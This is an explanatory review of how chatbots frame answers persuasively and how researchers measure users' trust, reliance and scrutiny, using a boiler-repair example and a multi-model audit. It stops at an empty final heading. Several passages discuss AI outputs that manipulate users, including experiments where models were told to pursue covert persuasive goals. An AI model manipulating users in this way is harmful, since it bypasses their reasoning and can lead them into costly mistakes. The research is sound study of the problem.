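# Persuasive framing in chatbot answers and how users respond to it

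## What does a persuasive chatbot answer look like?

Persuasive framing is presentation that invites the user to accept a chatbot's answer. The chatbot recommends one course of action, gives reasons for it in confident language and sets the alternatives aside. An answer can be framed this way whether or not anyone designed it to persuade. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text and produce the chatbot's replies. People now bring them major decisions about relationships, medical care and work, as Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra note in *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), but most experiments on AI persuasion have studied models instructed to persuade. Users of ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, readily credited it with authority because it seemed able to hold a conversation. Gulati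 and Oliver see the same pattern in users of today's chatbots in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026).

A small household decision is enough to show the parts. A homeowner writes that a nine-year-old gas boiler has broken down twice this winter, and asks whether to repair or replace it. The two answers below are inventions. Both recommend replacement. The first is plain and qualified:

> I'd lean towards replacing it. Two breakdowns in one winter suggest more will follow. But I don't know what failed, and if it was a cheap part, a repair could give you several more years. It would help to have a heating engineer price both before you decide.

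The second is persuasive:

> Replace it. A boiler that breaks down twice in one winter is at the end of its life, and a new one will cut your gas bill and come with a long guarantee. This is clearly the right decision. Repairing it would be throwing good money after bad, and every month you wait costs you more.

| Part | Persuasive answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Directive (what to do or choose) | "Replace it." | "I'd lean towards replacing it", with a step to take first |
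| Justification (the reasons) | End of the boiler's life, lower bills, a guarantee | Two breakdowns suggest more |
| Confident wording | "Clearly the right decision" | "Lean", "suggest", "could", "I don't know what failed" |
| Dismissal of alternatives | Repair is "throwing good money after bad" | Repair may be worthwhile if the part is cheap |

Both answers contain a directive and a justification, without which advice would be of little use. They differ mostly in the last two rows. The persuasive answer has no hedging, which is researchers' term for words that signal uncertainty, such as "could" and "suggest". It dismisses repair partly with an open remark about wasted money and partly by not mentioning the cheap part. A reader who knows little about boilers can dispute the remark but probably won't notice the omission.

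The wording doesn't show whether the advice is good. If the main heat exchanger has cracked, replacement may well be right, and the persuasive answer gets the homeowner to that decision faster, without a second quotation. If a sensor has failed, a homeowner who follows the same answer pays for an unnecessary new boiler. The plain answer allows for either case but leaves more work for a person with no heating.

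### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An answer that only informed would give the usual lifespan of a boiler, the price of common parts and the price of a new installation, and leave the choice to the user. In practice, informing is hard to separate from persuading, because any selection of facts favours one option or another. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) count presenting facts as persuasion whenever the facts are likely to change a user's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. They call an AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to have that effect through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to have that effect, exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and does so in ways likely to degrade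 the person's decision-making.

Other writers use "persuasion" only for the honest kind. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) reserves the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which works by deceiving them, separately. The wider usage suits chatbot answers better because one answer can both persuade honestly and manipulate. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between the two is "hard to sustain in practice", and give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session.

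How we judge the boiler answer depends heavily on facts outside the text. If the new boiler would be no more efficient than the old one, the promise of a lower gas bill misrepresents the choice. The closing line about the cost of every month's delay plays on people's tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains, but it is also true if the old boiler wastes gas. The answer makes the decision worse for a homeowner who would otherwise have called an engineer, but does very little harm if the homeowner already has an engineer's report. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test: rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. If the new boiler is no more efficient, the claim about the gas bill would fail that test once the homeowner compared the two efficiency ratings.

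How a chatbot persuades is a separate question from whether it causes harm. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning, even if the person ends up no worse off. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Honest persuasion can also do damage. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone who follows good arguments for giving a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. A chatbot that has never seen the boiler may likewise be missing information that matters.

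The definitions differ on whether manipulation requires intention. Philosophers who write about manipulation between people usually say that the manipulator must mean to influence someone, and commonly hides the attempt. El-Sayed and colleagues dropped this requirement and defined AI outputs by their likely effect on the reader, so a researcher can classify a text without first deciding whether a language model can intend anything. Two years later Akbulut and colleagues, building on the same framework, brought back the word "deliberately". In their experiments, the purpose came from the researchers, who instructed the model to pursue a covert goal, which a homeowner's chatbot ordinarily isn't told to do.

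Persuasive techniques can still appear. Poungpeth and colleagues open with a made-up reply to a student who wants to know what to do about depression that is interfering with coursework. The reply mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, adds that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40%, and recommends asking about accommodations. The first statistic also works as social proof (many others are in this position) and the second as evidence for the advice. Poungpeth and colleagues call this spontaneous persuasion, and they found it almost everywhere in an audit of simulated conversations.

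Developers' published rules address a different danger, that of hidden purposes. OpenAI lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among its aims for its models. Anthropic gives its Claude models the rule of thumb that influence is a red flag for manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out about it. The persuasive boiler answer could easily pass both rules, since it is openly one-sided and has no purpose to hide.

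### Two meanings of "framing"

The word "framing" also has a narrower meaning, which causes confusion when people compare studies. In "persuasive framing" it refers to the presentation of a whole answer, all four parts together. In some lists of persuasive techniques, Framing is a single technique, roughly the selective emphasis of one side of a situation. Poungpeth and colleagues used a list of 40 techniques that includes Framing alongside others such as Logical Appeal and Encouragement. In one of their examples, a reply to a smoker gives the death toll from smoking and then turns to the "good news" that quitting can sharply reduce the risk. They label the death toll as evidence-based persuasion and the turn to good news as Framing.

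For the boiler, Framing in the narrow sense would be choosing between "already nine years old" and "only nine years old". This device can be absent from an answer that is persuasive throughout and present in one that is plain and heavily hedged. A percentage for Framing in an audit therefore measures how often the device occurs, not how many answers are persuasive overall.

### Why such wording might work

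The most influential account of how messages change minds is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. "Elaboration" means thinking an argument through. People who are motivated and able to do this take the "central route". They weigh the arguments, and strong ones persuade them more than weak ones. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues that are easier to judge, such as how fluent the message is, how long it is or who seems to be speaking. The model predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer and stand up better to counter-arguments.

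The homeowner with the broken boiler is motivated to evaluate the answer but has little ability to do so. Someone who doesn't know what a heat exchanger does has no good way to weigh a claim that the boiler is at the end of its life, and may instead judge the answer by its fluency and length. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) counts emotional framing among such peripheral influences and describes bypassing deliberate scrutiny as typical of manipulation. Peripheral cues aren't necessarily manipulative, though, since clear prose is also one and it helps readers.

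Poungpeth and colleagues apply the model to their own results. They place the human replies in their comparison, which relied more on emotion and personal testimony, nearer the peripheral route, and the LLM replies, which used logic and evidence, along the central route. This interpretation needs care because the routes describe what happens in a reader, while an audit examines only the text. Two homeowners can read the same answer about a new boiler and take different routes. One who checks whether the boiler really would lower the gas bill takes the central route, while one who is reassured by the number of reasons takes the peripheral route.

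Confident wording persuades because people tend to take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Between people the habit often works, because sounding sure is linked to knowing. A plumber who has seen a fault fifty times tends to sound surer than a neighbour who is guessing, and stands to lose customers by sounding sure and being wrong. A chatbot can produce "this is clearly the right decision" as easily with no information about the fault as with the engineer's report, and it loses nothing if the advice is bad. The likely result, according to Gulati and Oliver, is that timely, confident and consistent replies lead users to expect reliability, whether or not anyone can verify the system behind them. They also point to the halo effect, in which one good quality influences how people judge others, so that a fluent or polite chatbot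 seems accurate.

These are reasons to expect an effect. Experiments that change only one of the four parts at a time are needed to measure how large the effect is and to find which part produces it.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust, reliance and scrutiny need separate definitions because people conflate them in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude. Gulati and Oliver use a standard definition of it as the willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects well of another's intentions or behaviour, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user adopts an answer, adopts part of it or ignores it. Scrutiny is the effort a user makes to test the answer by thinking it through, questioning the chatbot or looking elsewhere.

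Whether users follow a chatbot's answer is often a poor guide to how much they trust it or how carefully they checked it. A homeowner who thinks poorly of chatbots may still order the new boiler one recommends, because the house is cold and the engineer can't come until Thursday. Another may trust the chatbot completely but have the old boiler repaired because they can't afford a new one. A third may buy the new boiler only after two engineers also recommend it. The first and third homeowners make the same purchase, so the purchase alone would not distinguish them.

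Appropriate reliance means accepting a chatbot's answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, and researchers have several formulas for measuring it. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance. A persuasive style that made people accept every answer would increase both their reliance on good advice and their overreliance on bad advice.

Being trusted is also different from being trustworthy. Gulati and Oliver observe that factory operators learn a machine's limits through training and repeated checks of its performance, so their trust is partly based on what the machine can do. Trust in a chatbot can form within a few exchanges, based on the manner of the conversation. Gulati and Oliver argue that making a chatbot more trustworthy could make people trust it less, since open statements about its error rates and limitations would make it seem less competent. This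 is a prediction based on earlier research, and they report no new experiment. They also liken chatbots to skilled salespeople whose employers set the goals. The comparison fits a chatbot that carries advertising better than one whose owner gains nothing from a sale.

Chatbots give wrong voting directions often enough to matter. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the organisation Innovating for the Public Good put voters' common questions to seven AI services. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were out of date or wrong on a stated fact. Some of those errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. These figures measure only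 accuracy, so they don't show how confident the wrong answers sounded. A voter with a reason to check could catch most of these errors in a minute or two on the election office's website.

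## How are users' trust and scrutiny measured?

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which can be as short as four statements. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 200 people use an AI classifier to help them decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then rate four statements on a seven-point scale. One read "I think I can trust the AI", and another said that they trusted it to keep their best interests in mind. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, which suggests that all four measured a single attitude. This consistency doesn't show that participants' trust matched the quality of the classifier, or that they acted on that trust.

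Each participant also rated their trust only once, after judging all 16 reviews. If someone believed the classifier on twelve reviews and doubted it on four, their rating couldn't show whether those four were the ones it got wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected ratings of this kind, covering trust, confidence, usefulness and the like. It concluded that such ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately.

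### Agreement, weight of advice and belief change

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. This counts a homeowner who had already decided to buy a new boiler as relying on the chatbot that recommends one. Researchers can avoid this by recording the person's answer before showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person changed to its answer.

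Neither figure measures whether following the advice was wise. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) points out that if an AI is right in two out of three cases and people follow it in two out of three, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. The result depends on whether the recommendations they reject are all right, all wrong, or a mix.

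When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice they receive. Suppose a homeowner guesses that a replacement sensor costs £40, the chatbot says £80, and the homeowner settles on £70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Whether 0.75 is a good result depends on the sensor's actual price. If it costs £80, the homeowner should have moved further, but if it costs £45, they should hardly have moved at all.

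The formula is also unreliable when the guess and the advice are close together. A homeowner who starts at £78, hears £80 and ends at £83 gets a weight of 2.5 for a change of only £5. If the homeowner starts at £80, the formula gives no result because it divides by zero. Researchers have to choose a rule for such cases, and the choice affects the average. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) inferred acceptance from a similar ratio, which compared people who received AI advice with a group who didn't, and set acceptance to zero whenever the ratio was negative or above 1.

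Researchers usually measure changes in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid" before and after they discussed it with GPT-5. The model argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or lower and against it otherwise. The score is the change in the direction the model argued for, so moves from 30 to 45 and from 70 to 55 both count as +15.

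This scoring needs a control group because people rarely give the same rating twice. An unusually low first rating will tend to be followed by a higher one, even without any argument. Because the model always argues towards the other side of the midpoint, some of that drift would look like persuasion. Moore and colleagues therefore had a control group talk with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats, and compared the two groups.

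They also asked for a rating after every message from the model. Among the people whose ratings they traced, about half barely changed their ratings. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reversed the change. Ratings taken only before and after would have missed this pattern. Even careful measurement of belief change doesn't show whether the new belief is better than the old one, and for a claim about social media there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

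### Following right advice and resisting wrong advice

Where there is a right answer, researchers can compare it with the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Schemmer and colleagues use these to calculate two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the user starts wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the user switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the user starts right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the user keeps the right answer.

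A perfect user would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw the classifier's verdict without an explanation scored 0.30 on AI reliance and 0.72 on self-reliance. They resisted most of the wrong advice but also turned down most of the right advice when they needed it, a difference that an agreement rate would not show.

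Both ratios leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the advice, because there is no way to tell whether the person then relied on the AI or on themselves. They therefore miss cases where a persuasive answer reinforces a mistake. For example, a homeowner who wrongly believes the boiler is beyond repair may cancel the engineer's visit after a chatbot agrees with great confidence. An older scheme counts this as overreliance because it depends only on whether the final answer follows wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis found ten experiments using each approach, so two papers that both report overreliance may be counting different events.

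Asking for a first answer can also change what people do next. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) describe "cognitive forcing", a technique for reducing overreliance in which people must make their own prediction before they see the AI's. Researchers measure reliance with nearly the same procedure, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for a first answer. People often consult a chatbot before they have an answer of their own, so these experiments may understate how readily people accept a chatbot's wrong answer.

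### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Another approach is to ask people how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked for this probability. They also calculated the model's confidence, which participants never saw, from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. In one of their illustrations, the model's confidence in an answer is 0.46 and the reader's is 0.95.

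The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them, with each judged against how often the answers are right. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers, and average the differences:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

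If a user is 90% confident in ten answers and 60% confident in ten others, and six answers in each group are right, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.3 in the first group and zero in the second. The average of these differences, 0.15, is the user's expected calibration error. The calibration gap is the difference between this error and the same measure calculated from the model's confidence. Because the calculation uses absolute differences, a high error could come from too much confidence, too little, or a mixture.

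The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's area under the curve (AUC) and the users'. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The user in the example scores 0.5 if ties count as half, because the answers they felt sure about were right no more often than the others.

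Someone can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A user who is 60% confident in every answer from a chatbot that is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reports that AUCs for models' own confidence cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, so closing the discrimination gap between users and models would still leave users believing some wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found gaps in both calibration and discrimination, but narrowing them did not make participants' own answers more accurate, perhaps because people who rightly doubt an answer don't always know a better one.

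### Signs of scrutiny

Users can report the same confidence after an hour's research or a glance, so researchers need evidence of effort to measure scrutiny. The most direct evidence is whether users check sources. Warren and colleagues recorded whether 208 people assessing an AI fact-checker opened the two evidence documents behind each verdict, and 64% opened both for every claim. They report that only 10–28% of people clicked external links in earlier experiments. The difference is probably due largely to convenience, since the documents in the newer experiment were one click away on the same page. Opening a document also doesn't prove that the person read it.

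People may also check a chatbot's answers elsewhere. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants installed a browser extension that recorded when they switched away from the chatbot's window, a sign that they were using another tool. The extension would not record participants checking an answer on their phone or asking a friend.

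Some experiments let participants choose between relying on an AI's answer and checking it. In the Rel-A.I. experiments, which *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) tried to reproduce with simulated users, people see an incomplete answer from an AI and choose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, but people in the pilot sessions read the evidence and ignored the AI. Changing the options to "Use AI Prediction" and "Do more research" solved that problem. However, people choose more research both when they think the AI is wrong and when they are unsure, so a follow-up question distinguished the two reasons. Participants did no research after making the choice, so it measures only what they intended to do.

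Researchers can also look at the user's next message in real conversations. A homeowner who is told to replace a boiler and asks "could it just be the sensor?" is testing the answer. A reply of "thanks" is harder to interpret, because the homeowner may go on to order the boiler or may call two engineers first. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with LLMs, acknowledges that such records leave users' private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Follow-up questions therefore show only the minimum amount of scrutiny, since users may also check answers outside the conversation.

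Response time is easy to record, but hard to interpret as a measure of scrutiny. Someone who accepts a long answer within three seconds can't have examined it closely, but someone who takes forty seconds could have been thinking carefully, reading slowly or doing something else. If the persuasive version of an answer is longer than the plain one, people will take longer to read it even if they don't check anything, so a fair comparison needs answers of similar length.

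Suspending judgment means answering "I don't know" when one doesn't know enough to answer. Researchers measure it by offering that option and counting how often people choose it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used this method and found that people chose the option less often when they had AI advice. A drop is worrying if people still don't know the answer, but it reflects learning if the advice is right and they can see why.

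### Better judgment or a readier yes?

If users accept more answers after a change in wording, they may have become better at recognising right answers or more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, separates these possibilities. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to AI advice by counting each right answer a user accepts as a hit and each wrong answer they accept as a false alarm.

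The theory assumes that each answer gives the user an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from right and wrong answers overlap, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The user accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. Two numbers describe the user:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is 1.28. The first number, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A higher d′ means the user is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second number, c, is the criterion, the position of the threshold. It is 0 for a user with no leaning either way and negative for one who leans towards accepting.

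In an invented example, users accept a plain answer 90% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. They accept a persuasive version with the same content 95% and 75% of the time. The plain version gives d′ = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c = −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. The persuasive version gives d′ = 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97 and c = −½ (1.64 + 0.67) = −1.16. Discrimination (d′) has barely changed, while the criterion (c) has fallen by about 0.4, so persuasion has mostly made users readier to accept an answer whether or not it is right. If d′ had stayed at 1.03, users who accepted 95% of right answers would have accepted about 73% of wrong ones, so only about two of the 15 extra percentage points of overreliance reflect poorer discrimination.

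*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice made people follow it more, and the increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The overall score for appropriate reliance still rose by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns that these gains are not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

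The same formulas make different experiments easier to compare. Warren and colleagues' participants used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.99 and a criterion of about −0.13. The participants told right from wrong predictions about as well as the invented users did but were much less inclined to accept them, perhaps because they could open the evidence or because the alternative to accepting a prediction was doing more research, not rejecting it outright.

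Short experiments make d′ unreliable. A participant who sees four right answers and accepts all of them has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used d′ to measure how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones. It avoided infinite values by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials. This changes four out of four to 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90, so d′ depends heavily on the correction when there are so few trials. Even with 40 right and 40 wrong answers, the sampling error on a d′ near 1 is about 0.3, several times the difference between the plain and persuasive versions above.

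### When a readier yes helps

Whether readier acceptance helps users depends on how often the chatbot is right. For questions with two options, where rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, the users' final accuracy is

accuracy = p·a₁ + (1 − p)(1 − a₀)

Here p is the chatbot's accuracy, a₁ is the rate at which users accept right answers, and a₀ is the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The first term is the share of answers that are right and accepted, and the second is the share that are wrong and rejected. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, the plain version gives 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80, and the persuasive version gives 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.81.

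| | Plain version | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers (a₁) | 90% | 95% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (a₀) | 60% | 75% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.77 | −1.16 |
| Users' accuracy with a chatbot that is right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Users' accuracy with a chatbot that is right 50% of the time | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The persuasive version gains five points on right answers and loses fifteen on wrong ones, so it helps overall only if the chatbot is right more than 75% of the time. In signal detection theory, the best criterion for accepting an answer depends on how often the chatbot is right. For a user with a d′ of 1.03 and a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the criterion that produces the most correct judgments is about −1.35, so persuasion pushes the user in a useful direction. If the chatbot is right half the time,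 the best criterion is 0, and the user was already too ready to accept its answers.

With more than two options, a user can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, therefore counted a recovery from an AI error only if the participant also found the correct solution. The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight. A homeowner who wrongly rejects advice to replace a boiler may spend an afternoon getting a second quotation, while one who wrongly accepts it pays for an unnecessary boiler. If wrong acceptances do much more harm than wrong rejections, persuasion can leave users worse off even when it raises their accuracy.

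### Stated trust and actual reliance

People who report more trust in an AI also rely on it more, but only to a modest extent, so trust questionnaires are an easy but imperfect substitute for measuring reliance directly. Across Warren and colleagues' 208 participants, the correlation between stated trust and following the AI's advice was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations within each of the three groups that made up the sample. These are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation, because the groups didn't differ significantly in trust or reliance. A sign error seems the most likely explanation.

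Trust and reliance don't always change together. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched the claims in an LLM's answers about research papers with the supporting evidence. They reported less trust in LLMs than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real change in reliance. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to the classifier's verdicts, relative AI reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.39, but average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them.

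Trust ratings can also fail to reflect large differences in performance. Cohen and colleagues gave people logic problems from the American law school admission test, along with an AI's answer and one of three kinds of supporting information. Accuracy ranged from 47.0% to 72.5% across the three groups, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The most accurate group gave the highest average rating, though, and with only 20 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a weak link between trust and performance.

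Trust and reliance diverge partly because people rely on sources for reasons other than trust. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, citing its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They avoided human experts for fear of looking incompetent. These findings come from interviews and from students thinking aloud, so the evidence of reliance is partly self-reported, but embarrassment is a plausible motive that no trust questionnaire would measure.

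### What counts as a mistake

Users may not know enough to meet the standard of accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right nine times out of ten on a subject its user knows nothing about. The user's best policy is to accept every answer, but accepting the wrong ones will count as overreliance, even though the user has made no error of judgment. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for random errors that nobody could detect, and apply case-by-case judgment only to errors with a pattern that people can learn to spot.

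Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and the appropriate level as the rational decision-maker's. A person can fall short of this standard through "reliance loss", which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and "discrimination loss", which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

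Suppose a rational decision-maker would get 80% of cases right, while always following whichever is more accurate overall, the person or the AI, would get 70% right. Good judgment about when to follow the AI can therefore add ten percentage points. If the person scores 72%, and the best possible score for someone who follows the AI equally often is 78%, then reliance loss is (80 − 78) / 10 = 0.2 and discrimination loss is (78 − 72) / 10 = 0.6. Persuading this person to follow the AI more often or less often would help little, because they need help recognizing which recommendations are good. The method requires researchers to know how often the person and the AI are right in each kind of case, which is feasible in an experiment but rarely possible for everyday conversations.

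Experiments also contain far more errors than their AI systems would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on about 86% of ordinary reviews, but they chose reviews for the experiment so that half of its verdicts were wrong. Cohen and colleagues selected problems so that the AI was right on exactly six in ten. Researchers have good reason to do this, because a very accurate AI would give too few wrong answers to measure how people respond to them.

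Such experiments estimate a₀, the chance that a user accepts a wrong answer. The share of all answers that mislead people is (1 − p)·a₀, where 1 − p is the chatbot's error rate. If users accept 75% of wrong answers, 1.5% of a chatbot's answers mislead them when it is wrong 2% of the time, and 30% do when it is wrong 40% of the time. This calculation assumes that users are equally likely to accept a wrong answer whether errors are rare or common. Participants who see a mistake in every second answer may become warier than ordinary users, who might go for weeks without noticing one.

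Researchers also designed most of these measures for a different kind of AI than chatbots. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used participants without special expertise, and seven simulated the AI. They also found that most such research used tasks with a fixed right answer, where people could only accept or reject the AI's advice. A chatbot's advice is often partly right, and users can accept part of it and argue with the rest. A homeowner who replaces a boiler on a chatbot's advice may never learn whether repairing it would have been cheaper, and a researcher would also struggle to score that decision.

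## Do chatbots write persuasively when nobody asks them to?

Chatbots give reasons in almost every reply, so under a broad definition of persuasion they persuade nearly all the time. They push users towards a particular choice much less often, and on some subjects their advice is more hesitant than advice from people.

### An audit of everyday conversations

Poungpeth and colleagues published the broadest audit of spontaneous persuasion in April 2026. They took ten popular posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, mental health, politics and plain explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. The questions included why so many people now react badly to gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years, and whether a tool for gaining followers could get a YouTube channel suspended.

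A language model played the user until the user had the information they wanted. It wrote in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting, correcting the chatbot or telling a personal story. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 played the chatbot. They were told only to write the next reply in half of the conversations, and to convince the user that their answer was correct in the other half. Combining 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions gave 6,000 conversations.

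Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40. Of 7,657 replies written without instructions to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. Of 372 popular Reddit replies to the original posts, 63.4% contained at least one. The table shows three of the techniques, with some rates calculated from the differences Poungpeth and colleagues report. Reflective Thinking means prompting users to think for themselves, for example by asking a smoker why they want to quit now.

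| Technique | Models, no instruction to persuade | Models told to persuade | Reddit replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Framing (narrow sense) | 34.3% | 52.7% | 4.9% |
| Reflective Thinking | 21.3% | 3.7% | 2.7% |

The instruction to persuade increased Framing and cut Reflective Thinking by 17.6 percentage points. Some of that drop may be due to the three-label limit, since a question at the end of a reply goes unrecorded if other techniques have already used all three labels. Reddit users relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony, and only they made threats.

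The subject of a conversation mattered more than the user's style. Logical Appeal appeared in 82.0% of replies in the forum for plain explanations, 78.0% in marketing and 75.9% in politics. It was much less common in mental health, where Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies, compared with 19.6% overall. The 15 user styles made little difference, although the models gave more compliments to users who told personal stories.

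The models also differed in how often they used each technique. Claude Sonnet 4 used Logical Appeal 9.2 points more often than the average and cited evidence 8.0 points more often. GPT-5 used Framing 8.3 points more often than the average, and Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions 11.1 points more often. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that developers' training choices shape how a chatbot persuades, since models built on similar technology differ so much.

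### How much of this is persuasion?

The figure of nearly 100% depends on counting explanations as persuasion. In one of the worked examples that Gemini received, a chatbot explains that nicotine patches deliver a controlled dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, so the body can adjust gradually. The example labels this Logical Appeal. Any good answer about how patches work would get the same label, and so would the plain boiler answer, because it gives two breakdowns in one winter as a reason to expect more. The audit therefore shows that chatbots almost always offer a justification, but it doesn't measure how often they give a directive, sound certain or dismiss the alternatives.

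The labels are also unreliable for individual techniques. Two experts independently labelled 53 replies, and Poungpeth and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.847 for all labels pooled but only 0.597 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that the experts agreed well on common techniques and less well on rare ones. At least one expert also labelled 58.3% of the techniques that Gemini reported in these replies. All three worked examples contained techniques, which may have made Gemini more likely to report them, although its instructions allowed it to report none. Labelling errors could easily account for part of an eight-point difference between two models.

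The comparison with Reddit has two further problems. Gemini was less accurate on Reddit comments than on chatbot replies (73.3% against 98.1%), and any techniques it missed in the comments would exaggerate the gap. Also, the models were answering a neat question, while people on the politics forum were often reacting to a news headline. The difference in Logical Appeal, 68.9% against 22.6%, is probably too large to be due to these problems alone, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

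Simulated users have no real decision to make and no money at risk, so they may not reply as people would. Poungpeth and colleagues also caution that a reply containing a persuasive technique isn't necessarily persuasive. Only experiments with people can measure whether a reply persuades.

### Verdicts and decisions in real conversations

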